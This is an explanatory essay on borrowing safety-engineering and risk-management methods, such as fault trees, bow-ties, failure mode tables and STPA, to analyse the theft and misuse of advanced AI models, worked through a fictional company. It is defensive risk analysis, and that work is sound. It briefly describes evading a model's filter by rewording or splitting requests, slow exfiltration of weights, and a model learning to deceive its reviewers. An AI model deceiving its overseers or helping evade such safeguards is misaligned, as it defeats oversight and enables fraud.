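# Safety engineering and operational risk management applied to the spread and misuse of advanced AI

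## The problem and the disciplines that are being borrowed

Safety engineering developed around aircraft, chemical works and nuclear power stations, operational risk management in banks, and cybersecurity in organisations that needed to protect their computers from attackers. Practitioners in all three fields work out how things can go wrong, estimate how often and how badly, and add safeguards. In recent years researchers, regulators and some developers have tried to apply these methods to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The methods are relevant to two problems in particular: capable systems reach people whom their developers never meant to have them, and some people use AI systems to do harm.

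Proliferation is the spread of a model, or of an equal capability, to more people and organisations. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users of a hosted model send requests to servers run by the developer or another provider, and do not receive the weights. Suppose an engineer leaving an AI company copies the weights of its best hosted model and posts them on a file-sharing site. A month later, several hundred strangers are running the model on rented computers without the company's filters. No one has been harmed yet, but the company cannot recall the copies.

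Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. In a hypothetical case, a man with an ordinary paid account on a hosted model uses it to write letters that look like a bank's, sends them to ten thousand pensioners and empties the accounts of those who reply. He is a threat actor, someone who tries to cause harm on purpose. He has no copy of the model, and the company that hosts it can still close his account.

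A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the leaked copy or the model's ability to write a convincing letter. Harm is the damage that results, in lives, money or other losses. A barrier is any measure that stops a hazard from leading to harm or limits the harm. A safeguard is a barrier that an AI developer builds, such as a filter on the model's answers. Fraudsters wrote to pensioners long before AI, so analysts also need a baseline risk, which is the risk of the same scenario without meaningful use of AI. Uplift is the increase in a threat actor's reach or success due to AI.

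### Engineers, bankers and security teams

Safety engineers study how a system can cause an accident, considering the machine together with the people and surroundings it works among. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists their main activities as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) places AI safety within this tradition and draws general lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear plants, with particular attention to rare events with a very large impact.

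Operational risk managers start by asking what losses an organisation's people, processes and systems will produce, and which named manager has to answer for each. Much of their work concerns routine problems, such as a mistyped payment or a password that still works after its holder has left. The work is also partly compulsory. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that banking regulation requires banks to estimate their risks.

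Security teams ask what an opponent will do. Their basic tool is the threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They test it by red-teaming, in which colleagues or contractors play the attacker.

People in each discipline would ask different questions about the departing engineer who copied the weights to a drive. A safety engineer would ask why the design let one person do this at all. A bank's risk officer would ask whose job it was to withdraw the engineer's access, and how often that step had failed before. A security analyst would ask who might have paid for the drive, and what the buyer would have tried if the engineer had refused.

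Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude work that aims to reduce harm by other means, such as philosophical work on what it means to align a system with human values, or proposals to license developers according to the computing power they use. They distinguish the claim that engineering methods define the field, which they reject, from the more modest claim that lessons from safety engineering apply to AI. Borrowing from safety engineering requires only the more modest claim.

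### What "risk" means

The word "risk" has long been hard to define. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that one of the first things the Society for Risk Analysis did was set up a committee to define it. After four years, the committee recommended that each author explain their own usage.

The definition that many analysts have since adopted comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, they argued, is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the full set of triplets:

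R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The table applies this to a fictional company with a hosted model. All the numbers are invented. Each row describes the worst event of a year, so no two rows can apply to the same year. In years that no row describes, nothing notable happens.

| Worst event of the year | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter fraud through ordinary accounts | 0.6 | $1 million | 0.701 |
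| Break-in and extortion at a hospital | 0.1 | $20 million | 0.101 |
| Attack on a payment network with a stolen copy of the model | 0.001 | $2 billion | 0.001 |

The last column sums the probabilities from the bottom row up. Plotting these totals against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. The table illustrates why they objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". The formula gives $2 million a year for both the hospital and the payment network, but a $20 million loss every ten years or so requires quite different preparations from a $2 billion loss once in a thousand years. An analyst can also count deaths and financial losses separately, which turns the curve into a surface.

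One difficulty with the definition that matters a good deal for AI is that no list of scenarios is complete. Critics had made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an entry to the list for all the scenarios nobody had thought of. That entry needs a probability like any other, and one piece of evidence about it is that no such event has happened yet. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record, which is short for advanced AI.

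The other difficulty is the shortage of data. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. They set the scale of probability with a lottery, so that 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. On this view, missing data is no reason to avoid probabilities, because probability is the way to handle the lack of data. If an event could recur but nobody has counted how often it does, the analyst spreads probability over the possible frequencies and narrows the spread as evidence comes in.

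They also separate risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. They express this symbolically as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. The risk that remains after safeguards are accounted for is called the residual risk.

*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) still builds on Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and contrasts quantitative analysis with qualitative assessment, whose results are adjectives such as "small" instead of numbers. Scoring schemes fall between the two. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

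### The risk management cycle and its two standards

Standards set out how an organisation should manage risk, and most of them arrange the work as a cycle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The paper comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and uses "frontier AI" to mean the general-purpose systems described above.

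In planning, the organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it and where its own responsibility ends. Before it has any results, it also decides how much risk it will accept. Identification produces a list of hazards, the events they could lead to, the barriers already in place and the possible consequences. This list is usually kept in a risk register, where the letter fraud would be one entry. The register should also record the assumptions behind each entry.

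Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each listed risk. For this, AI developers rely mainly on tests of what the model can do, and they may add findings from outside testers and reports of actual use. Evaluation compares the estimates with the criteria set during planning, and the organisation then decides whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it or add barriers. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it is acceptable. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation run alongside all five stages. Because a barrier against one risk can create another, the organisation repeats the stages.

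Most versions of this cycle draw on two international standards, which define risk differently. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment.

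Consider the hospital break-in under each definition. A company that follows ISO 31000 looks at what the event would do to its own objectives, through lawsuits, lost customers or a regulator's order. Injured patients enter the account directly only if the company has made the safety of strangers one of its objectives. Under Guide 51 their injuries are the harm, whoever's customers they may be. The choice also affects what counts as a remedy. Insurance is a respectable way to treat a risk to a company's finances, and it leaves the patients exactly as exposed as before. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such transfers of risk for this reason. They take the order of their stages from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority for the content, and Touzet and colleagues likewise find ISO 31000 less relevant to AI because the risks extend far beyond the developer. It does cover matters that a safety analysis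 can easily leave vague, such as who inside the organisation has authority over a risk and who answers for it. (A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* was at the committee-draft stage in January 2026.)

Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last, because even well-designed guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A rough equivalent for AI would be to remove dangerous material from the training data first, then filter the model's answers, and rely on terms of use last.

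Ziosi and colleagues went through the cycle stage by stage and sorted the unsolved problems into three classes:

- **Lack of scientific or technical consensus.** Nobody has settled, for example, how to describe the effectiveness of barriers that have no long record of use.
- **Misalignment with established risk management.** AI practice either departs from the standards or puts them under strain. How to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms is a problem of this class.
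- **Poor implementation of what people already agree on.** Several frameworks tell developers to look beyond the intended use of a system, yet most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which someone could misuse it.

The first class presumably needs research, the second new or revised standards, and the third incentives or enforcement. The paper itself proposes no solutions. It warns that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers have not examined it closely.

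### What most AI developers do instead

The large developers mostly follow a shorter procedure. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and sets a limit on it, called the capability threshold. It then chooses test scores that would suggest a model has reached the threshold, and runs the tests. If the model reaches those scores, the developer's own rules require stronger security for the weights and stricter safeguards on use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in these terms. It objects that they set out the developer's duties but leave largely open who further down the line may obtain the capability, which bears directly on proliferation.

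Governments have used an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

The wording of the limits shows how far they are from Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. One developer's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, has a "High" threshold for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and a "Critical" one for those that present a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So there is a figure for size, though a general one, and none for probability. The reviewers gave the framework 0%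 on whether it states its tolerance for every risk in full numbers. (Their criterion asks for severity multiplied by probability, the very formula that Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading, but the framework would have failed a test based on triplets too.)

Critics conclude that a capability threshold measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk model. The model's output, expressed as harm and likelihood, also depends on who the threat actors are, which targets they choose and what lies on the path between them. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safeguard is hard to justify, or to set at the right strength, without a concrete harm scenario behind it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a hazard is a set of scenarios paired with their damage, without the probabilities that a description of risk would include. A model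 would get the same test score behind identity checks as on a file-sharing site, although the risk would differ.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of the harm itself. Capability thresholds are still attractive because a developer can measure a capability in its own laboratory before release, while the probability of an attack depends on people it does not know.

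### Where AI differs from a reactor or a bank

Three features of AI will challenge every borrowed method, and the first is the lack of a stable intended use. Kaplan advised anyone starting a risk assessment to write a very clear description of the "as-planned" scenario, so that everything else could count as a departure from it. That description takes a paragraph for a pump, but it is harder to write for a general-purpose model. People use the model for homework, legal drafting and network maintenance, other companies adapt it and build it into their own products, and its capabilities change with its instructions and tools.

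Guide 51 requires the people who draft safety standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that the supplier did not intend and that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples of the people involved are the elderly, children and persons with disabilities. The definition covers a child who climbs on a washing machine. It is much less clear whether it covers deliberate wrongdoing, such as a man setting out to rob pensioners, which is what "misuse" means in discussions of AI.

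The developers of an advanced AI model choose the data, computing power and training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers therefore have no complete blueprint of the model's internal logic, and that attempts to reconstruct one have so far had limited results. An engineer who wants to know how a valve can fail, by contrast, has a drawing of it. Developers learn how a model behaves largely by watching it, and good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Tests can also miss abilities the model already has, for instance when testers allow it fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will.

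Finally, people who misuse AI can adapt to barriers, unlike physical hazards such as corrosion. A fraudster blocked by one company's filter can reword his request, open an account with a competitor or download an open-weight model. The probability of misuse in a risk table therefore depends partly on the barriers and on what opponents know about them. Security teams have always dealt with such opponents, but most safety engineering methods come from fields where the main hazards were wear, error and bad luck.

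## Tracing causes and consequences with trees, tables and bow-tie diagrams

Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk requires a list of scenarios, and engineers have several standard techniques for producing one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces two of them, the fault tree and the event tree, to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which first applied them on a large scale. Its analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities using rules of logic.

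Touzet and colleagues surveyed the techniques that high-risk industries use and gave an AI example for each. Besides the trees, their survey covers failure mode tables and bow-tie diagrams. It also includes preliminary hazard analysis, which is a quick pass through checklists early in a design, and system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for faulty control instead of faulty parts.

### Fault trees

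A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event. The analyst asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach basic events, whose probabilities they can estimate. Gates connect each event to its possible causes. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. From the finished tree, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event and list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause it.

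For the fictional company with a hosted model, the top event is that within a year an unauthorised group can run an equally capable model without safeguards. An OR gate joins three branches. All the probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the branches are independent.

- Theft: outsiders gain access to the weights (0.10) AND, once they have it, export them without anyone noticing (0.30).
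- Insider leak: an employee passes the weights on (0.01).
- Equal open-weight release: another developer publishes a model that is just as capable, and the group strips out whatever safeguards it has (0.50).

The AND gate multiplies its two probabilities, so theft has a probability of 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. For the OR gate it is easiest to work out the chance that none of the branches happens and subtract it from one:

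P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.03)(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.52

Simply adding the branches would give 0.54, because it would count a year with both a theft and a release twice.

If the company spends heavily on security and halves the probability of theft, the total falls only to about 0.51. Even if it ruled out theft and leaks, the total would still be 0.50. Halving the probability that an equally capable open-weight model is released would lower the total to 0.28, but another developer makes that decision. The company could press for common rules on releases or help likely victims prepare for such a model being freely available.

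Security can still be worth the money. If the top event were "our own weights leave our control", the release branch would drop out, the total would be about 0.04, and halving theft would cut that total by more than a third. Security would also matter more for the original top event if open-weight models were far behind the company's own. With a release probability of 0.05, halving theft would reduce the total from 0.088 to 0.074. The theft figure is based on little evidence, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

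The minimal cut sets, by contrast, show how many events each outcome requires. Theft needs two events, so the company has two chances to stop it, but a leak or a release needs only one. The leak may look like a single event only because the tree doesn't break it down further. An employee has to be willing to leak, have access to the weights and get a copy out of the building. An analyst who drew those three events under an AND gate would find more places for a barrier.

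Point estimates also don't show how little anyone knows about some of the branches. If the release probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the total ranges from 0.23 to 0.81. Varying the theft probability from 0.01 to 0.10 moves the total only from 0.51 to 0.55. Better information about competitors' release plans would therefore improve this estimate far more than another study of the company's own security.

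Monte Carlo simulation extends this exercise to every input at once. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. Where there are no records to base the ranges on, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give estimates anonymously, read a summary of the group's reasons, and then revise their estimates.

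The survey suggests Bayesian networks for events that are not independent. In these networks, the probability of each event depends on the state of its causes. The survey also covers copulas, functions that describe the dependence between risks separately from the probability of each one.

### Event trees

An event tree runs forward from a single initiating event. At each step the analyst asks a question, usually whether a barrier works, and draws one branch for yes and another for no. The branches lead to a set of end states, each with a probability. The example in Touzet and colleagues' survey begins with the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the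 new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

The company's case can continue in the same way, with the fault tree's top event as the initiating event. An unauthorised group now has the model. Suppose the probability is 0.4 that the group attacks a hospital within the year, 0.25 that the hospital's defences miss the attack, and 0.2 that the hospital then has no usable backups. These numbers are also invented, and each assumes that the previous step has happened.

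| End state | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Attack that the defences stop | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Break-in with a quick recovery | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Break-in with a long outage | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.02 |

Each row becomes one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets once an estimate of the damage is added. The probabilities assume that the group has the model, so multiplying the last row's probability by 0.52, the chance that it does, gives a probability of about 0.01 for a long outage by this route. Halving the chance of theft would lower that figure by less than 2 per cent, whereas halving the chance of unusable backups would halve it. Engineers often build a fault tree under each question in the event tree to estimate how likely that barrier is to fail.

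### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, why, what would follow and what might prevent it. A common extension ranks the entries by a priority number:

priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor is typically scored from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. In one example from Touzet and colleagues' survey, the part being analysed is the training method that rewards a model for answers human reviewers prefer. The failure is that the model learns to trick the reviewers and later takes harmful actions of its own. This failure is rated unlikely, but it ranks high because it would be catastrophic and the chance of detecting it is extremely small.

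Here is what such a table might look like for the fictional company, with invented scores.

| Part | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check on new accounts | Accepts a forged document | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| Monitor on outgoing data | Misses weights that leave slowly over several weeks | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Filter on the model's answers | Passes a reworded request for a scam letter | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 |

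The result is a list of jobs in order. On these scores, the company would start with the identity check.

### The bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right through one central event. Lines run from each cause to the central event and from there to each consequence, and the analyst marks the barriers on these lines. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the central event, and those on the right are meant to limit the harm if it happens.

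In the company's bow-tie, the knot is again an unauthorised group running an equally capable model without safeguards. The line from theft passes through access controls and the monitor on outgoing data. The line from an insider leak passes through a rule that copying the weights takes at least two people, and the prompt removal of departing staff's access. The company has no barrier on the line from another developer's release. Any barrier there has to come from that developer, which may test its model before publishing it, or from a regulator.

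On the right, one line leads to fraud against pensioners, and the barrier is a bank's hold on unusual transfers. Another leads to the hospital break-in, where the barriers are the hospital's defences and backups. A third leads to an attack on a payment network, where the operator may be able to isolate the affected part.

In this diagram, the company owns most of the barriers on the left and hardly any on the right. It can no longer suspend a fraudster's account once he runs the model himself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same loss for models released on purpose. Developers can no longer monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Users can also strip out any labelling built into the model to mark its output as AI-generated.

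Counting the barriers on a bow-tie diagram can give false reassurance, because two barriers on the same line may fail together. For instance, an attacker might be able to switch off both with one stolen administrator password.

### A systematic search for hazards

All these diagrams depend on the analyst's list of causes and hazards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to improve that list for AI. Probabilistic risk assessment, used in the nuclear and aerospace industries, combines hazard lists, trees and probabilities. The paper's framework deliberately favours breadth over depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

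Its main tool is a taxonomy of the "aspects" of an AI system, in four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, for example about software vulnerabilities. Affordances are the interfaces, tools and surroundings through which it acts, and impact domains are the parts of the world where harm would occur. The categories divide into groups, then into individual aspects, clusters of hazards and single hazards. Assessors go through the groups or aspects one at a time, so they have to consider areas they might otherwise skip.

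At each stop they apply three kinds of analysis. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine this aspect at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask which harms become possible. In competence-incompetence analysis, they ask what could go wrong if the system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful. In the third, they look at combinations. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow attacks that no two of them would.

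The assessors then trace each pathway forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system. If they work backward from a harm such as a long hospital outage and find a cause that none of their forward pathways included, the list has a gap.

To estimate likelihood, the framework breaks a scenario into steps. In a simple case:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

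With invented values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, the answer is 0.009. The assessor would report only the likelihood level that contains this number, because nobody can estimate the probability of unprecedented events that precisely. There are nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds beyond 1:10¹², and six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A fixed table assigns a risk level from 0 to 9 to each combination of likelihood and severity.

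The framework comes with a spreadsheet workbook in which assessors record each scenario along with their evidence, assumptions and doubts. The workbook then produces a report card showing the highest risk level found in each group of aspects, since an average could hide the worst scenario. Team members first make their estimates independently, then discuss any large differences and use the highest estimate if they still disagree.

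Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that the resulting list is complete, and they consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. They present the individual hazards in the taxonomy as examples that assessors must add to. They do claim that a systematic search covers more hazards than a list of commonly discussed risks, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked how it decomposes scenarios and its two-way tracing. Their approval suggests that the method makes sense to practitioners, but it does not show that people who use it find more hazards.

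A direct test would have several teams assess the same AI system, some with the workbook and some without, and compare their lists of hazards with each other and with later incidents. Wisakanto and colleagues mention studies of hazard coverage only as a possible future use of the workbook. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists an alpha version from November 2024 as the workbook's current release and a detailed case study as upcoming. The project's own comparison of methods for assessing AI risk, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, rates probabilistic risk assessment the most balanced and refers readers to a forthcoming paper for the details. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the approach "robust and defensible".

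### Misuse without a broken part

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that fault trees and failure mode analysis are the wrong tools for AI. Engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically because of a flaw in its design, and keeps failing until someone changes the design. Khlaaf also points out that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. For example, a model that helps a fraudster by writing a convincing imitation of a bank's letter has not malfunctioned.

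The framework's defenders can reply that it also covers harm that involves no malfunction. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* treats a "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model past its restrictions) and the use of the model by a hostile actor as an initiating event, as a factory's analysts would treat a machine failure. Fault trees, as Jackson and colleagues define them, already include human errors and external events, and none of the basic events in the company's fault tree is a malfunction of the model. Wisakanto and colleagues' category of competence hazards is meant for systems that succeed at something harmful.

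This seems right about the structure of a tree, which can hold any event that someone can describe. The objection is stronger against failure mode analysis, because its rows are parts, but the method still works for barriers. An identity check has a function and can fail to perform it, which is why the company's table lists barriers and leaves out the model's ability to write letters.

The probabilities are harder to justify, because attackers adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the first hundred failures inform the next attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent trials will underestimate the risk. To use invented numbers, if every attempt had a fixed 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 63 per cent. If the chance rose to 2 per cent after fifty failures, that probability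 would be 78 per cent. An event tree that has a single branch for whether the defences miss the attack does not account for this learning unless the analyst adds it.

Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving. Developers would describe the conditions in which a system is meant to work and assess its risks under those conditions. They could enforce some of the conditions on their own servers, but none on a stolen copy.

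### Multiplying scores

Priority numbers have a different, arithmetical problem. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose that in the company's table a severity of 10 stands for a loss of $2 billion and a 5 for $1 million, and that an occurrence of 2 means once in a thousand years and a 6 means every other year. The missed theft of weights then costs an average of $2 million a year and the forged document $500,000. The theft is also harder to detect, which widens the gap. Yet the forged document gets the higher priority number, 180 against 160, because the severity scores differ only by a factor of two while the losses differ by a factor of 2,000. Rare catastrophes are the most likely to be ranked too low, because so much of their importance lies in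 the size of the loss.

Defenders can reply that the number is only meant to decide what to examine first. Touzet and colleagues use it this way, and in their example the extreme score is a reason to invest in proper quantification. This defence is fair if someone does the quantification and the most severe failures get a closer look even when their product is low. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid the multiplication by tying each likelihood level to a range of odds, describing each severity level in terms of actual harm, and combining the two in a table. Some of the problem remains, because one scenario can still be several times more probable than another with the same pair of levels.

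### Routes missing from the tree

A tree includes only the routes that someone thought of. The company's fault tree leaves out at least one, in which a group trains its own model on the hosted model's answers until it comes close to the original. Nothing in the calculation would look wrong without this route, but adding it with an invented probability of 0.20 would raise the total from 0.52 to 0.62.

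Jackson and colleagues trace the problem to classical probabilistic risk assessment's assumption that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance. This assumption works for equipment with well-understood parts and operating limits, but language models have neither. Analysts can use the taxonomy's prompts, trace in both directions, include Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all entry, and revise the tree whenever tests or incidents reveal something new. Each of these steps makes an omission less likely or less damaging, but analysts cannot use them to show that the list is complete.

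An incomplete tree can still be useful for comparing the routes it contains. With the missing branch added, halving the chance of theft lowers the total by less than one percentage point, while halving the chance of an equal open-weight release lowers it by nineteen, so the order of priorities stays the same. The total is less reliable, because every independent route left out makes it too low. This matters most when a company compares the total with a fixed limit, since one omission could make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

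## Mapping who controls access and use

Fault trees and event trees represent an accident as a chain of events. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, proposed a different model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, often because they lack accurate information about what it is doing. This can happen even when every part works as designed.

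*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the idea with a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its computer had to switch off the engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The legs shook as they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors signalled a landing. Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, add that the software requirements did not mention these false signals and engineers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor. The computer shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software followed its instructions, so a search for a broken part would have missed the cause.

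Leveson's model describes such cases as a loop. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses each action by applying rules to its process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. The lander's rule was sound, but its process model wrongly had the craft on the ground. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that under Leveson's approach "it's a control problem, not a failure problem". He contrasts this with the usual inquiry into an outage, in which engineers ask "why" five times to find a root cause.

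### The four steps, applied to a hosted model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this model before an accident happens. Its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The example is again the fictional company with a hosted model. The company has an automated policy filter, an abuse team that investigates suspicious accounts, and a team that vets new customers, and a regulator oversees it.

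The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system over which the people running it have some control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up a fence on that roof but not on the neighbour's.

The company lists three losses: pensioners lose their savings, hospital patients come to harm, and honest customers lose a service they depend on. It then names two hazards: someone preparing an attack has working access to the model (H1), and an honest customer has no access (H2). Without H2, the analysis would favour suspending everyone. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "nobody preparing an attack has working access", and add what must happen if the constraint is broken. In this example, the company must notice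 the access and end it before the attack begins.

Next, the analysts draw the controllers in a control diagram, with those that have the most authority at the top. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The table gives the same information.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets duties for the company, orders changes, imposes fines | Incident reports, audits |
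| Customer-vetting team | Approves, refuses or limits an account | Identity documents, payment details, stated purpose |
| Abuse team | Suspends or restores an account, changes the filter's rules | Filter alerts, usage logs, outside complaints |
| Policy filter | Blocks or passes a request or an answer | Text of the request and the answer |

The filter controls what customers can do, and the abuse team controls the filter. Rismani and colleagues stress that one component can both control and be controlled. The table already shows a gap in that the vetting team never learns which approved customers turned out to be fraudsters.

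**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities. For "suspend an account", they might write:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The abuse team does not suspend an account that is producing fake bank letters | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The team suspends a contractor who is using the model to repair a hospital's network after a break-in | H2 |
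| Mistimed | The team suspends the fraudster after he has all the letters he needs, or so early that he moves to other accounts before the team has found them | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The suspension lapses after thirty days and the fraudster resumes, or it continues for weeks after the contractor has proved who she is | H1, H2 |

The same analysis applies to the other controllers. For the regulator, an obvious danger is acting at the wrong time. Leveson warns in *Engineering a Safer World* that standards "can take years to develop or change" and may fall behind current technology.

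**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why a controller would take each unsafe action. Beginners often get stuck at this step, which is one reason Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. The procedure also helps reviewers find gaps. Here is one scenario for the suspension that comes too late.

A fraudster pays twelve people to open accounts in their own names. Their documents are genuine, so the vetting team accepts them. He spreads his requests across the accounts and asks only for polite letters about a change of bank details. Many honest firms need such letters, so the filter passes nearly all of them. The abuse team examines an account after five alerts in a week, but none of the twelve has more than two, so the team still believes they are separate small customers in good standing.

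One payment card pays for all twelve accounts, but only the vetting team sees card details, and it has no routine for passing them on. On the fourth day, a bank sends samples of the letters to several AI companies. This company receives them at a general address, and customer support takes five days to forward them. The abuse team searches its logs, finds the accounts and suspends them on the ninth day, after all ten thousand letters have gone out.

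The filter, the identity check and the alert rule all worked as designed, but the abuse team had the wrong process model because one piece of feedback never reached it and another came late. The analysts would therefore require that the abuse team can see when accounts share a payment card, and that banks have a contact address the team checks every day. A stricter filter would have helped little because the requests looked ordinary.

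Rismani and colleagues add a kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which the system's capabilities change and outpace the existing safeguards. For instance, an update might make the company's model fluent in a language its filter handles badly.

### Security without a list of attackers

The scenario would be much the same whoever the fraudster was. William Young and Leveson built on this point when they extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec, which was already the subject of a workshop tutorial in 2013 (Thomas, 2013, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*). Their analysis starts with the losses and the system states that lead to them, unlike a conventional threat model, because an organisation has more control over its own system than over who wants to attack it. The steps are the same as in STPA, except that analysts also ask how someone could cause each unsafe action on purpose.

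For example, criminals attacking the hospital could send the company false complaints about the contractor so that the abuse team suspends her. An honest mistake could also get her suspended. The company could reduce both risks by requiring a second person to review any suspension of a customer who protects a hospital, and it can adopt this rule without knowing who might send the complaints.

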